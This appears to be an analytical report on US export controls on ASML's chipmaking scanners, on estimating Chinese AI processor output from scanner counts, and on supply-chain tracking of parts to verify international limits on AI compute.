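ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said a full servicing ban could reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating income by 16 to 17 per cent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Based on 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, the lost revenue would exceed €4.5 billion. Estimates of the service revenue at stake are usually $1 billion to $1.5 billion, according to IO+'s October article. Dassen's figure therefore probably includes lost sales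 of new machines, since few fabs would buy a scanner they couldn't have serviced.

IO+ estimates that Chinese sales worth up to $9 billion in total are at risk. The loss from 2027 would probably be smaller, because ASML's business in China is already shrinking. The company expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The softer rule on servicing should reduce the loss further, depending on how many licences Washington grants.

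#### Chinese substitutes and older chips

Dassen also argues that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines. He is probably right that demand for Chinese scanners would grow, but the bill would also cut their makers off from Japanese and German parts. Chinese companies still build very few immersion scanners, so they would be slow to replace foreign machines even if demand were strong.

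The controls could do more serious harm to buyers of ordinary chips. Fabs also use immersion scanners to make older kinds of chip for cars and appliances, and the country-wide control would cover those scanners too. A Chinese fab that makes only such chips would need a licence to buy a new scanner, which officials would normally refuse, and permission to have its old one serviced. Carmakers learned during the Nexperia dispute how quickly a shortage of simple chips can stop production. Most existing machines would keep running, though, so any shortage would probably develop slowly.

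### Whether scanners would run without ASML

An immersion scanner needs frequent calibration to keep its overlay within limits, and its laser contains parts that wear out. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says tighter sales rules and an end to servicing could make Huawei's existing scanners obsolete within a few years. In a November article, IO+ predicts that the share of good chips will fall within 12 to 18 months, but gives no source for that estimate.

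Critics quoted in IO+'s October article think Chinese chipmakers could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already have. The chipmakers could also use some machines for spare parts. However, copying a worn laser component is much easier than making a new lens, and a fab that dismantles one scanner to repair another loses capacity.

The closest precedent is the loss of American support. Lam, Applied Materials and KLA can no longer service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, yet SMIC still makes such chips. Etchers and inspection machines evidently keep working for some time after their makers stop servicing them. This is only a rough guide to scanners, which are harder to maintain, and the fabs may have found replacement parts and help from the makers' former employees.

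On this evidence, ending ASML's support completely would probably reduce output gradually and make chips more expensive, but not disable the scanners. It might affect machines still in storage sooner. CXMT and Yangtze Memory have bought enough scanners for three years of expansion, according to IO+. The bill counts installation and calibration as servicing, so ASML could need an American licence to set up a scanner it had already delivered.

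The same definition includes refurbishing, repair, training and remote software updates, so it could affect many smaller companies too. A Korean or Taiwanese workshop that cleans and recoats chamber parts for a listed fab might need a licence for each job. The June amendment suggests enforcing the servicing rule partly through an existing ban on working with goods after a known violation. That ban suits a smuggled machine better than one ASML sold legally, so the Commerce Department would probably need a new rule as well.

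The licensing policy now matters more than the licence requirement. The June text would have officials certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase directly follows a passage about a presumption of denial, so it could mean that officials should normally refuse, or only that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike. If the Commerce Department were as lenient on servicing as it was on earlier applications to supply SMIC, most scanners would keep running normally.

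### China's countermeasures

China could punish companies that comply with the act. In 2026 it adopted decrees that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to follow foreign sanctions, according to IO+. If ASML has agreed to maintain SMIC's scanners and Washington refuses the licence, ASML would have to break either American law or its contract. Suppliers with factories in China are especially exposed because the Chinese government could seize or restrict their assets there.

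China could also cut exports of critical raw materials to Europe and the United States. Sjoerdsma says that he has seen no sign of planned retaliation and that Beijing regards the bill as an American matter, according to the German investor page *ASML Aktie* (2026). This may change once the Dutch government or ASML starts to enforce the restrictions, since China blocked Nexperia's exports only after the Dutch had taken control of the company.

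Rare earths have already helped China delay one American rule, the Affiliates Rule. The suspension ends on 10 January 2027, so the two governments may be negotiating an extension just as the 240-day period for allies begins.

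## Estimating AI chip output from machine counts

Supporters of the MATCH Act want to stop sales of immersion scanners because Chinese fabs use them to make AI processors. Their case depends partly on how many processors the scanners could produce, which two American think tanks tried to estimate in 2026. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calculates what one year's purchases could print. In September, Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan, two former US officials at the new Center for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), published an inventory of Chinese fabs' whole fleet. All four researchers want tighter limits on the scanners, so their assumptions deserve some scrutiny.

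### Two counts of one fleet

Fedasiuk and Torres start from ASML's annual report, which records 129 immersion scanners shipped worldwide in 2024. They then apply CNAS's claim that 70 per cent of these went to Chinese buyers, which gives about 90 machines. They describe the whole fleet only as "several hundred".

According to CTS's more detailed count, reported in Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, Chinese-owned fabs imported about 343 immersion scanners from ASML between 2012 and early 2026. About 270 belong to the 1980i family, which the Dutch government still licenses case by case. Another 28 are newer models, and about 45 are older.

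| | Fedasiuk and Torres | Brown and Khan |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet | "Several hundred" | About 343 |
| Imports in 2024 | About 90 | About 90 |
| Imports in 2025 | No estimate | 89 |
| Main question | Can the scanners meet Huawei's needs? | Can the fleet match US output by 2035? |
| Main result | 90 scanners could start several million 7-nanometre-class wafers a year | The whole fleet could supply about a tenth of US output |

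The agreement on 90 scanners in 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both figures may derive from the same 70 per cent share. Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* notes that nobody can reconstruct the CTS counts from ASML's published data. ASML's accounts still support the general picture, since China accounted for 41 per cent of its system sales in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025.

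The CTS total is also a count of imports, so it includes any scanners that fabs have since retired or re-exported. It leaves out foreign-owned fabs in China. *Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous commentator @lithos_graphein (2026), gives an estimate of 350 scanners in operation, which may be the CTS import figure rounded up.

### From scanners to processors

A scanner count becomes an estimate of processors in two steps:

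wafers a year = scanners × wafers exposed per hour × working hours ÷ immersion exposures per finished wafer

processors a year = wafers a year × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

A die is one of the rectangular chips that a fab cuts from a finished wafer, and yield is the share of dies that end up in a working product. The example below uses Huawei's Ascend 910C, an AI processor that combines two large dies in one package. It assumes every scanner in the 1980i family is used only to make the 910C.

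- **Scanners:** 270, from the CTS count.
- **Speed:** 275 wafers an hour, the lower end of the range of 275 to 330 that Fedasiuk and Torres give.
- **Working hours:** 8,760, which is every hour of the year. Fedasiuk and Torres evidently use the same number, because their "theoretical ceiling" of 2.4 million passes per machine equals 275 × 8,760.
- **Exposures per wafer:** 34. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* says a 7-nanometre chip takes up to 34 patterning steps with immersion scanners, against nine with EUV.
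- **Dies per wafer:** 80. This is a geometrical estimate that assumes a die of about 665 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for 106 such dies by area, but the round edge wastes about a quarter of them.
- **Yield:** 15 per cent. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports two CSIS figures from 2025. About 20 per cent of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies were fully functional, and about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging. Multiplying the two gives 15 per cent.

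Each scanner can make 2.41 million exposures a year, so 270 scanners can make 650 million. At 34 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 19.1 million finished wafers. A wafer holds 80 dies, of which 16 work. Each processor uses two dies, so a wafer yields eight processors, six of which survive packaging. The fleet could therefore produce about 115 million processors a year.

No one thinks China makes close to this many chips. The calculated ceiling is more than 140 times the roughly 800,000 Ascend processors that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, and Fedasiuk and Torres say most of those used wafers that TSMC had made in Taiwan before US sanctions took effect.

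The same method reproduces the AEI result. Ninety scanners could make 217 million exposures, enough for 6.4 million wafers at 34 exposures each or 2.7 million at 80, so "several million" wafers is a fair summary. But Fedasiuk and Torres understate the gap by comparing this number of wafers directly with Huawei's 800,000 processors. At six processors per wafer, their 90 scanners could make between 16 and 38 million processors a year.

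Brown and Khan more cautiously estimate that one scanner of the 1980i family could support production of more than 100,000 processors equivalent to the 910C each year, if the fab has the other machines it needs. The calculation above gives 425,000 per scanner, but it would give about 106,000 if the scanner achieved half its theoretical output and needed 68 exposures per wafer. Some reduction is realistic because fabs stop scanners for maintenance and for test wafers.

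### A tenth of American output

Brown told ChinaTalk that China's existing fleet of scanners could not match American production of AI chips through 2035. Even if China moved every scanner to its most advanced fabs and made only AI chips, he said, it would reach "something like a tenth" of the American level.

This is hard to reconcile with the CTS figure for a single scanner. If each of the 270 scanners made 100,000 processors a year, together they would make 27 million. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that a 910C performs about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. At that ratio, the scanners' annual output would equal about 16 million H100s. Aqib Zakaria, who co-hosted the interview with Brown, estimates the entire American stock of AI computing power at more than 30 million H100-equivalents.

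16 million would be a tenth only if the United States produced 160 million H100-equivalents a year. Brown is therefore probably comparing the Chinese fleet's output with much higher American output in the 2030s. He may also assume that much of the scanners' time goes to making the memory that the processors need.

The two studies are largely compatible, although one warns of enormous capacity and the other of a fleet that falls far short. Huawei now needs only a tiny fraction of what the scanners can print, but American production may grow well beyond their capacity.

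Brown's main concern is future imports. If China keeps buying about 90 scanners a year, he thinks it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within ten years, though he presents this as a possibility rather than a forecast. Those purchases would add 900 scanners to the present 343, making the fleet about 3.6 times as large. If the present fleet can supply a tenth of American output, the larger one would supply a little over a third. Imports alone would therefore not bring parity, and Brown's scenario also assumes that American growth tapers off while China accelerates and prioritizes AI.

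An import rate of 90 a year already looks too high. China's share of ASML's system sales fell to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 14 per cent in the second. These percentages cover every kind of scanner, so immersion sales may have fallen more or less than the total. Deliveries in 2024 also included a backlog of delayed orders.

### How far the answer moves

The result of 115 million depends on several uncertain inputs. In the next table, 270 scanners still run all year at 275 wafers an hour, but three of the other assumptions vary. The yields of 20 and 50 per cent are the share of dies on the wafer that work, before a quarter of the processors are lost in packaging.

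| Share of fleet making AI processors | 20% yield, 34 exposures | 20% yield, 80 exposures | 50% yield, 34 exposures | 50% yield, 80 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 115 million | 49 million | 287 million | 122 million |
| 20% | 23 million | 10 million | 57 million | 24 million |
| 5% | 5.7 million | 2.4 million | 14 million | 6.1 million |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 0.5 million | 2.9 million | 1.2 million |

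The highest estimate is nearly 600 times the lowest, although all the estimates use the same number of scanners. Most of that range comes from differences in the share of scanners assumed to make AI processors.

Working backwards from Huawei's production target shows why this share is so important. Fedasiuk and Torres give the target for 2026 as 1.6 million logic dies. With 16 working dies per wafer, Huawei would need 100,000 wafers, which take 3.4 million exposures at 34 per wafer or 8 million at 80. Between one and four scanners running nonstop could do this, or at most eight using the more cautious CTS figure. A real production line would need more, because scanners wait for other machines and a fab often reserves particular scanners for particular layers. Even so, Huawei could probably meet its target with a small fraction of the 270 scanners, so even an exact count of the fleet would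 not show whether Huawei had doubled its production or stopped it.

The evidence on yield is old and inconsistent. CSIS's 20 per cent figure was for SMIC's 7-nanometre process in 2025. Fedasiuk and Torres say yields may be as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process, which is considerably harder. Either the 7-nanometre yield is now higher or one of the figures is wrong. CSIS also counted only fully functional dies, though chipmakers can often sell a die with a few faulty sections as a slower product.

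The number of exposures is uncertain too. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a 7-nanometre chip, and say that a fab with immersion scanners must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones. The source AEI cites in its notes is a 2016 article, published before the industry adopted the 7-nanometre generation. Fabs can print many of the less demanding layers on dry scanners, which uses no time on the immersion scanners. The column with 80 exposures is therefore probably too pessimistic, but 34 exposures may be too few for a fab that lacks ASML's newest models and has to repeat more of its work.

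### What runs out before the scanners

AI processors share the scanners with many other products. These include 28-nanometre chips, as Ball (2025) told a House subcommittee, and Huawei's Kirin 9000S, a phone processor that SMIC has made with its 7-nanometre process. The CTS inventory includes scanners at memory makers, which would have to rebuild much of their plants before they could print processors.

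Even a fab dedicated to AI processors might lack other machines it needs. Brown says that limited access to etchers, deposition machines and other equipment under American controls also constrains Chinese chipmaking today. He deliberately leaves this limit out of his estimate, which covers the output the scanners would allow if Chinese toolmakers could supply everything else. He expects them to manage that long before they can make a competitive scanner.

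Memory may impose a tighter limit. An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of working-memory chips placed beside the logic dies. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so with two million stacks a year Huawei could finish only 250,000 processors, however many logic dies it had. Its target of 1.6 million dies would need up to 6.4 million stacks.

Fedasiuk and Torres name logic, memory and packaging as the three bottlenecks for Chinese AI chips. They consider logic the most consequential, but one of their sources, a September 2025 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, names high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. Their own estimate supports this in the short run, because scanners that can start several million wafers a year would not hold Huawei below a million processors. Memory and logic production also compete for scanners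 to some extent. According to Brown, the 1980i is good enough to make HBM2E and perhaps some of the next generation, HBM3.

Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory on a common base. When it fails, the manufacturer usually loses working dies and expensive memory. At the survival rate CSIS reported, Huawei would have to assemble four 910Cs for every three it could sell.

The calculation gives an upper bound only for the scanners it includes and the yield it assumes, and a higher yield would raise it. The CTS count covers only ASML scanners, so it misses any that fabs bought from Nikon and any built in China, though Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, wrote in October that the Chinese machines were not yet ready for production. Chinese fabs have also improved the performance of older ASML machines, according to OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip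 output by upgrading older ASML machines*, a summary of a Financial Times report, so a delivery record could understate what a scanner can do now. But the calculation also makes the unrealistic assumption that the whole fleet makes AI processors, which overstates output by far more than any of these omissions understates it.

### Counting processors and memory instead

Estimates based on finished chips vary much less than estimates from scanners, which can differ by a factor of hundreds. CSIS calculated that Huawei could make about 750,000 Ascend 910Cs, close to the 800,000 Ascend processors it reportedly shipped in 2025. Zakaria puts the stock of Chinese-designed chips in China at around one million H100-equivalents, or roughly 1.7 million 910Cs. He calls everyone's numbers hazy, but these figures differ by a factor of about two.

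However, shipments are a poor measure of what Chinese fabs can make. If most of the 2025 processors contained TSMC dies, Huawei's sales could rise while SMIC's output stayed flat. Sales could also fall when the stockpile ran out, even if SMIC was expanding quickly. To estimate domestic production, an analyst would need to know where the dies came from.

An estimate from memory supply works much like the scanner calculation. It divides the available HBM stacks by the number each processor needs, which gives a ceiling on finished processors. While memory is scarce, this ceiling is probably closer to actual output than the scanner-based one, and it does not depend on logic yield. Its main weakness is that outsiders can only estimate the size of the stockpile of imported memory. If Chinese memory makers expanded production enough, logic or packaging would become the limit and the method would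 overestimate output.

None of these methods measures all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Zakaria and a colleague estimate that these companies can remotely access nearly a million more H100-equivalents in data centres in Malaysia, Thailand and other parts of Southeast Asia.

Scanner counts are more useful for judging long-term potential than current production. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* argues that China cannot expand 7-nanometre production without imports until its own scanners are good enough. If Brown is right that other Chinese-made equipment will improve first, the limit that scanners set on output will become more relevant over the next ten years. That limit is now so far above actual output that halving the scanner count would hardly change an estimate of this year's production.

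### What suppliers' records could narrow

ASML knows how many scanners it has delivered, which models they were and where it installed them. The Dutch government should also know much of this from its licensing. Their records would show how many of the scanners are faster versions of the 1980i, which can process about 20 per cent more wafers an hour than the original. ASML's service staff may also know which machines fabs have retired.

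The total number of scanners is one of the better-known inputs, and using all 343 instead of 270 would raise the result by only 27 per cent. The share of the fleet that makes AI processors could change the result a hundredfold, so knowing where each scanner is would be more useful than knowing the exact total. If ASML's records showed that only 30 scanners stood in plants equipped for 7-nanometre production, the ceiling would fall from 115 million processors to about 13 million. With the CTS figure for output per scanner, it would fall to about 3 million.

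Chinese companies could make a machine's location a less reliable sign of what it produces. Brown and Khan warn that a fab could upgrade an ordinary production line, or move a scanner or its most important components to a restricted plant. Fabs could also divide the production steps between sites by sending half-finished wafers from one to another. A scanner in a plant that officially makes 28-nanometre chips might then expose some layers of an AI processor.

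Data from other equipment suppliers would improve the estimate more than a perfect list of scanners would. An analyst could use data from makers of etchers and deposition machines to calculate a separate ceiling on output for each process step. Data from suppliers of packaging equipment and memory-stacking machines would allow the same calculation for later stages. The lowest ceiling would be closest to what China can produce. The analyst would need records from companies in several countries, and from Chinese toolmakers for the equipment that fabs now buy domestically.

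Suppliers cannot see the product mix. A scanner prints whatever pattern is on the mask, so the same machine can print a phone processor and part of an AI processor on the same day. Spare-parts records would at most suggest how heavily the machine was used. Most suppliers cannot see yield either, because the fab learns which dies work when it tests them. An outside analyst would need the fab's own records of masks, wafer starts and test results to replace assumptions about product mix and yield with measurements.

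## Tracking suppliers to verify AI compute

Governments may one day agree to limit how many AI processors they make or how they use them, and each would want proof that the others were complying. Several researchers propose getting some of that proof from the chip supply chain. Nuclear inspectors have collected similar information about uranium enrichment equipment since the late 1990s. A small factory in Malaysia shows how hard it can be to recognise a suspicious part.

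### Centrifuge parts from a Malaysian workshop

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a thin-walled tube. In the late 1990s Libya sought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist whose secret network sold enrichment technology. Some of the parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, which had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam and normally machined parts for cars and oil equipment.

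Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published an account of the investigation. The middleman was B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, who presented the order as oil and gas work. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes, which were not controlled goods, from a German company's subsidiary in Singapore. SCOPE made 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four stages between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million at the time.

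Tahir had also placed a consultant, Urs Tinner, in the factory. Staff told the police that Tinner took back his drawings whenever they finished a component, and that he deleted the copies on the company's computer. He reportedly said he was protecting trade secrets, and nobody found this suspicious.

On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship BBC China in the Italian port of Taranto and seized five containers on their way to Libya. The police account lists nine types of part in boxes with SCOPE's logo, 25,442 pieces in all. They included 2,208 each of casings, molecular pumps and crash rings. If a centrifuge needs one of each, the matching numbers suggest roughly how many machines Libya was planning. But a customs officer would have needed the centrifuge's design to see the pattern. Even Malaysia's nuclear experts could not confirm from photographs that the parts belonged to a centrifuge.

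The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know what they were making. This conclusion deserves some caution because it relies heavily on what Tahir and SCOPE's employees told investigators, and the police were openly sceptical about the seizure itself. Malaysia's export records had not alerted the police, who began investigating only after CIA and MI6 officers visited them in November 2003.

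### What states declare to nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that its inspectors used to concentrate on facilities that states had declared, and that they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) was one response. A state that adopts this Additional Protocol has to give inspectors information about equipment as well as nuclear material.

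Annex I of the Additional Protocol to nuclear safeguards agreements lists manufacturing activities. Slovenia's version, published by the IAEA, requires "a description of the scale of operations" for each location that carries them out. The *1998 Protocol Addl to Safeguards Agreement Annexes* (1998) begins the list with making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling gas centrifuges. The list also includes making diffusion barriers, the porous filters used in an older enrichment method. A supplier can therefore fall under the protocol without handling uranium.

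Every three months, the state reports its exports of the equipment and non-nuclear materials listed in Annex II, giving the type, quantity, date and intended place of use. The IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. Inspectors can also ask to visit a manufacturer to resolve an inconsistency, and a state that cannot arrange the visit must try to satisfy them in another way.

Malaysia did not sign an Additional Protocol until 2005. Even if one had applied in 2002, it would probably not have exposed SCOPE. None of the nine types of seized part was a rotor tube, so Annex I would not have required Malaysia to declare the factory for making them. Annex II covers housings and molecular pumps specially designed or prepared for gas centrifuges. But Malaysia could have declared those exports only if someone had recognised what the parts were, and the shipping documents gave their destination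 as Dubai, not Libya.

One advantage of a similar scheme for chipmaking would be that most suppliers of important parts know what they are making. Cymer, for example, knows that its lasers go into lithography scanners. But a workshop that machines a ceramic ring to someone else's drawing is in much the same position as SCOPE.

### Proposals for AI compute

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes an international register of the equipment and components needed to make advanced chips. The register is part of a plan that would let governments stop any AI training run that uses more than a set amount of computation.

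The register has three tiers. The first covers EUV scanners, chip design software, implanters and inspection tools, as well as Zeiss lenses and Cymer lasers. The second covers supplies such as masks, pellicles, process gases and the quartz and silicon carbide parts inside process chambers. The third covers machines for packaging chips and making high-bandwidth memory.

An international body would collect declarations and inspect suppliers as well as fabs. Companies would label parts with barcodes or radio tags so that auditors could trace each part's chain of custody, the record of its successive owners. Companies that made undeclared transfers could lose access to the regulated components.

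Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the US rule on conflict minerals, which makes companies trace the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products. That precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, because many companies reported that they could not establish where their minerals came from. Some items on the register are also much harder to track than others. A lens can have a serial number, but a gas has at best a batch number, and anyone with access to design software can make copies of it.

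Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, focus on fabs and rate how ready the technology is for various ways of monitoring them. They give their highest rating to detecting new fabs being built and confirming that a fab has shut down, which satellite images and electricity use can show. Inspecting a working fab gets a medium rating. The lower rating makes sense because inspectors have to find out which chips the fab makes, while a fab that draws almost no power is not making any. The ratings cover only the technology, not whether a government would let inspectors in.

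In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that a concentrated supply chain is easier to verify. Only a few fabs make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the high-bandwidth memory and EUV scanners. He therefore expects new production to be considerably easier to track than chips already sold. He wants governments to preserve this concentration and send chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept verification later.

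Ansari (2026) makes a similar argument in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Ansari estimates that this advantage could disappear between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models on scattered hardware.

| Proposal | Equipment and materials named | Includes sub-tier suppliers |
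|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Scanners, implanters, inspection tools, optics, lasers, chamber parts, packaging machines | Yes, including Zeiss and Cymer |
| Barnett and colleagues | EUV scanners, silicon wafers | No |
| Barnett | EUV scanners, high-bandwidth memory | No |
| Ansari | EUV scanners, photomasks, silicon wafers | No |

The argument from concentration is convincing for TSMC and Samsung but weaker for China. SMIC makes its most advanced chips with immersion scanners, so a register of EUV scanners would miss them. Some of the toolmakers' suppliers, such as Zeiss, are as hard to replace as the toolmakers themselves. Inspectors could also use these suppliers' records to check the toolmakers' figures.

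### Who would report what

A workable scheme would start with a much shorter list than the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. It could cover parts that can carry serial numbers and have few makers and little use outside chipmaking:

- projection lenses for scanners
- light sources for scanners, and the laser chambers inside them
- electrostatic chucks made for advanced etchers
- radio-frequency generators made for one type of advanced machine

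Standard pumps, valves and flow controllers would stay off the list, because suppliers sell too many of them to too many industries.

Companies would report every three months to the authority that already handles their export licences. The national authorities would pass the reports to a small international office, much as states report to the IAEA.

| Company | What it reports | What its report can be checked against |
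|---|---|---|
| Part maker | Serial number and buyer of each part, and any repairs | Buyers' receipts |
| Contract manufacturer | Listed parts received, and the modules they leave in | Part makers' sales and toolmakers' receipts |
| Toolmaker | The machine each part goes into, the plant that receives it, and later replacements | Customs and licence records |
| Fab | Parts installed, removed, stored and scrapped | Toolmakers' service records and inspections |

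A contract manufacturer often does not know the final customer, so it would name only the company it ships to, and the toolmaker would provide the rest of the information.

Suppose Cymer reports in March that it has sold a laser chamber to ASML, and ASML reports in May that it has sent the chamber to a fab in Shanghai. The fab should report the same serial number by the end of June. If it does not, staff at the international office would first ask ASML whether the delivery was late, then ask the fab, and finally send an inspector.

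The office would also calculate a balance for each fab and each type of part:

missing parts = opening stock + parts received − parts sent away − parts scrapped − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors calculate the same kind of balance for uranium but have to allow for errors in weighing and sampling it. People can count laser chambers exactly, so any nonzero balance means someone made a mistake or diverted a part. A fab could still claim to have scrapped a chamber that it had passed on to someone else. To prevent this, the scheme could require the fab to return each worn chamber before receiving a new one.

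### Estimating production from laser chambers

Replacement parts can also indicate how heavily a fab uses its machines. In an immersion scanner's light source, electrical discharges in a gas-filled chamber produce thousands of ultraviolet pulses a second. The discharges erode the electrodes, so the chamber wears out after a certain number of pulses. Suppliers can measure this use closely, and one of them, Cymer, has sold service contracts that charge the fab by the pulse.

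The lifetime of a chamber depends on the model and on how the fab uses it, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a chamber lasts 30 billion pulses and each exposure of a wafer takes 30,000 pulses. The light source has two chambers that fire together. One pair then lasts for:

30 billion ÷ 30,000 = 1 million exposures

If a fab wears out ten pairs in a year, it has made about 10 million exposures that year. At 34 exposures per finished wafer, the lower of the two figures in the scanner estimates, that would be about 294,000 wafers.

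Huawei would need around 100,000 wafers to meet its reported production target for 2026. Making them would wear out about seven chambers at 34 exposures per wafer, or sixteen at 80. By comparison, China's 270 scanners of the 1980i family would wear out 1,300 chambers a year if they ran nonstop. Chamber sales could therefore reveal that a fab was running many more scanners than it had declared, but probably not that it had switched several thousand wafers a month from phone chips to AI processors.

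Sales can also mislead inspectors for a year or two. A fab might use up stockpiled parts, or keep worn chambers running and accept less stable light. A more sensitive resist would need fewer pulses per wafer. Orders might rise suddenly only because the fab expects new export controls. Inspectors could get better evidence by reading the pulse counter on each light source, but the fab would have to let them in.

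### A balance with 10,000 parts

Suppose the scheme covers 10,000 parts and 3 per cent of the records are wrong, because employees have mistyped serial numbers or forgotten to report repairs. Inspectors would find about 300 mismatches even if every company was honest. If they accepted 300 as normal, companies that kept unusually accurate records could divert up to 300 parts without raising the total.

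Inspectors could do better if they knew the normal error rate. With independent errors, the number of mismatches varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

√(10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 17

Ordinary errors would rarely produce more than about 334 mismatches, which is two standard deviations above the average. If companies also diverted 70 parts, inspectors would nearly always notice. But a new scheme would have no reliable estimate of the error rate. If the true rate could be anywhere from 2 to 4 per cent, honest companies could produce between 200 and 400 mismatches, and inspectors could easily overlook a hundred diverted parts.

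Inspectors can better distinguish mistakes from diversion by using serial numbers. When an employee mistypes a number, one part seems to be missing and an unknown part with a similar number appears. When a part is diverted, it goes missing and no similar number appears. If inspectors could explain four-fifths of the 300 mismatches by pairing similar numbers and calling the companies, only 60 would remain.

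A dishonest fab could avoid a mismatch by claiming that a diverted part was still inside its machine. Inspectors would then have to look for the part itself. If 60 of the 10,000 parts were not where the records placed them, a random check of 500 parts would find at least one with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 60 ÷ 10,000)^500 ≈ 95 per cent

If 300 were missing, about 100 checks would give the same probability. Many of these checks would require stopping and opening a machine, so fabs would resist frequent inspections.

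Whether 300 hidden parts would matter depends on what they are.

| The 10,000 declared parts | What 300 of them would supply | Could they equip a fab? |
|---|---|---|
| Laser chambers | 150 pairs, enough for 150 million exposures | No, but they could keep many existing scanners running |
| Electrostatic chucks | 75 etchers with four process chambers each | No, because each etcher needs many other parts |
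| 50 types of part in equal numbers | Six parts of each type | No, though they might help complete six machines |

None of these would equip a new advanced fab, which needs hundreds of complete machines of many kinds. Extra production at a fab that already has the machines is a more serious risk. The 150 pairs of chambers would be enough for 4.4 million wafers at 34 exposures each, or 44 times as many as Huawei needs for its target. To detect the diversion of seven chambers, inspectors would have to cut unexplained errors to below 0.1 per cent of the 10,000 records.

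A 3 per cent error would be even worse for complete scanners, because it would amount to ten of the 343 that Chinese-owned fabs have imported, and Huawei's target requires no more than about eight. But ASML's delivery records make such an error unlikely.

### Old stock, substitutes and secrets

The scheme would need an initial inventory, but nobody outside China has counted the spare parts that Chinese fabs own. ASML's records would not help much in counting second-hand parts, such as the Zeiss lenses reportedly used in a Chinese scanner. Unless inspectors made a full count at the start, a fab could leave some parts undeclared and use them for secret production.

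Some parts also fit several machines. A toolmaker might use the same chuck in an advanced etcher and an older one, so a sale of the chuck would show little about the chips the buyer makes. Covering every machine that can use the chuck would bring many ordinary fabs into the scheme, but leaving such parts out would give toolmakers and fabs an easy way to evade it. Inspectors would get the clearest results from parts that fit only one kind of machine, such as scanner lenses.

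Chinese substitutes would gradually weaken the balance. China is unlikely to make RSLaser, Cymer's Chinese competitor, report its sales to a foreign office, so if a fab bought fewer chambers from Cymer, the office might not be able to tell whether the fab had cut production or switched to RSLaser.

Companies also have good reasons to keep this information private, since purchases of parts can reveal a fab's expansion plans and how busy it is. One solution is to convert each serial number into a code that nobody can easily turn back into the number. If buyer and seller use the same method, they get the same code, and the international office can match their reports without seeing the number. Serial numbers are short, so the companies would also need a shared secret key to stop outsiders from working out the number by trying every possibility. But one mistyped digit produces a completely different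 code, so inspectors would face more unexplained mismatches and would have to ask for the original numbers to identify simple typing errors.

The greatest difficulty is getting China to cooperate, because its government has little reason to join a scheme that would help the United States enforce its export controls. Without reports from Chinese fabs, suppliers would know what they had shipped but not whether it was still in use or where.

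Barnett regards refusal by major powers as a serious obstacle, but he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are a useful precedent for an agreement that binds both sides. A similar agreement on chips would require the United States to open its fabs to Chinese inspectors, and Taiwan and South Korea would probably have to do the same.

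Stricter export controls would also reduce what suppliers know. If the MATCH Act ended most of ASML's sales and service in China, the company's engineers would no longer see many of the scanners there. Chinese fabs would buy more parts from companies outside the scheme. Western governments would then find it harder to tell how well the controls were working.

### Tracking finished chips instead

Finished AI chips are easier to identify than chipmaking parts. An advanced processor contains a secret cryptographic key that can prove its identity, while a laser chamber usually has only a label. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers after the real servers had gone to China. A fab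 could similarly put copied labels on worn-out laser chambers and show those to inspectors.

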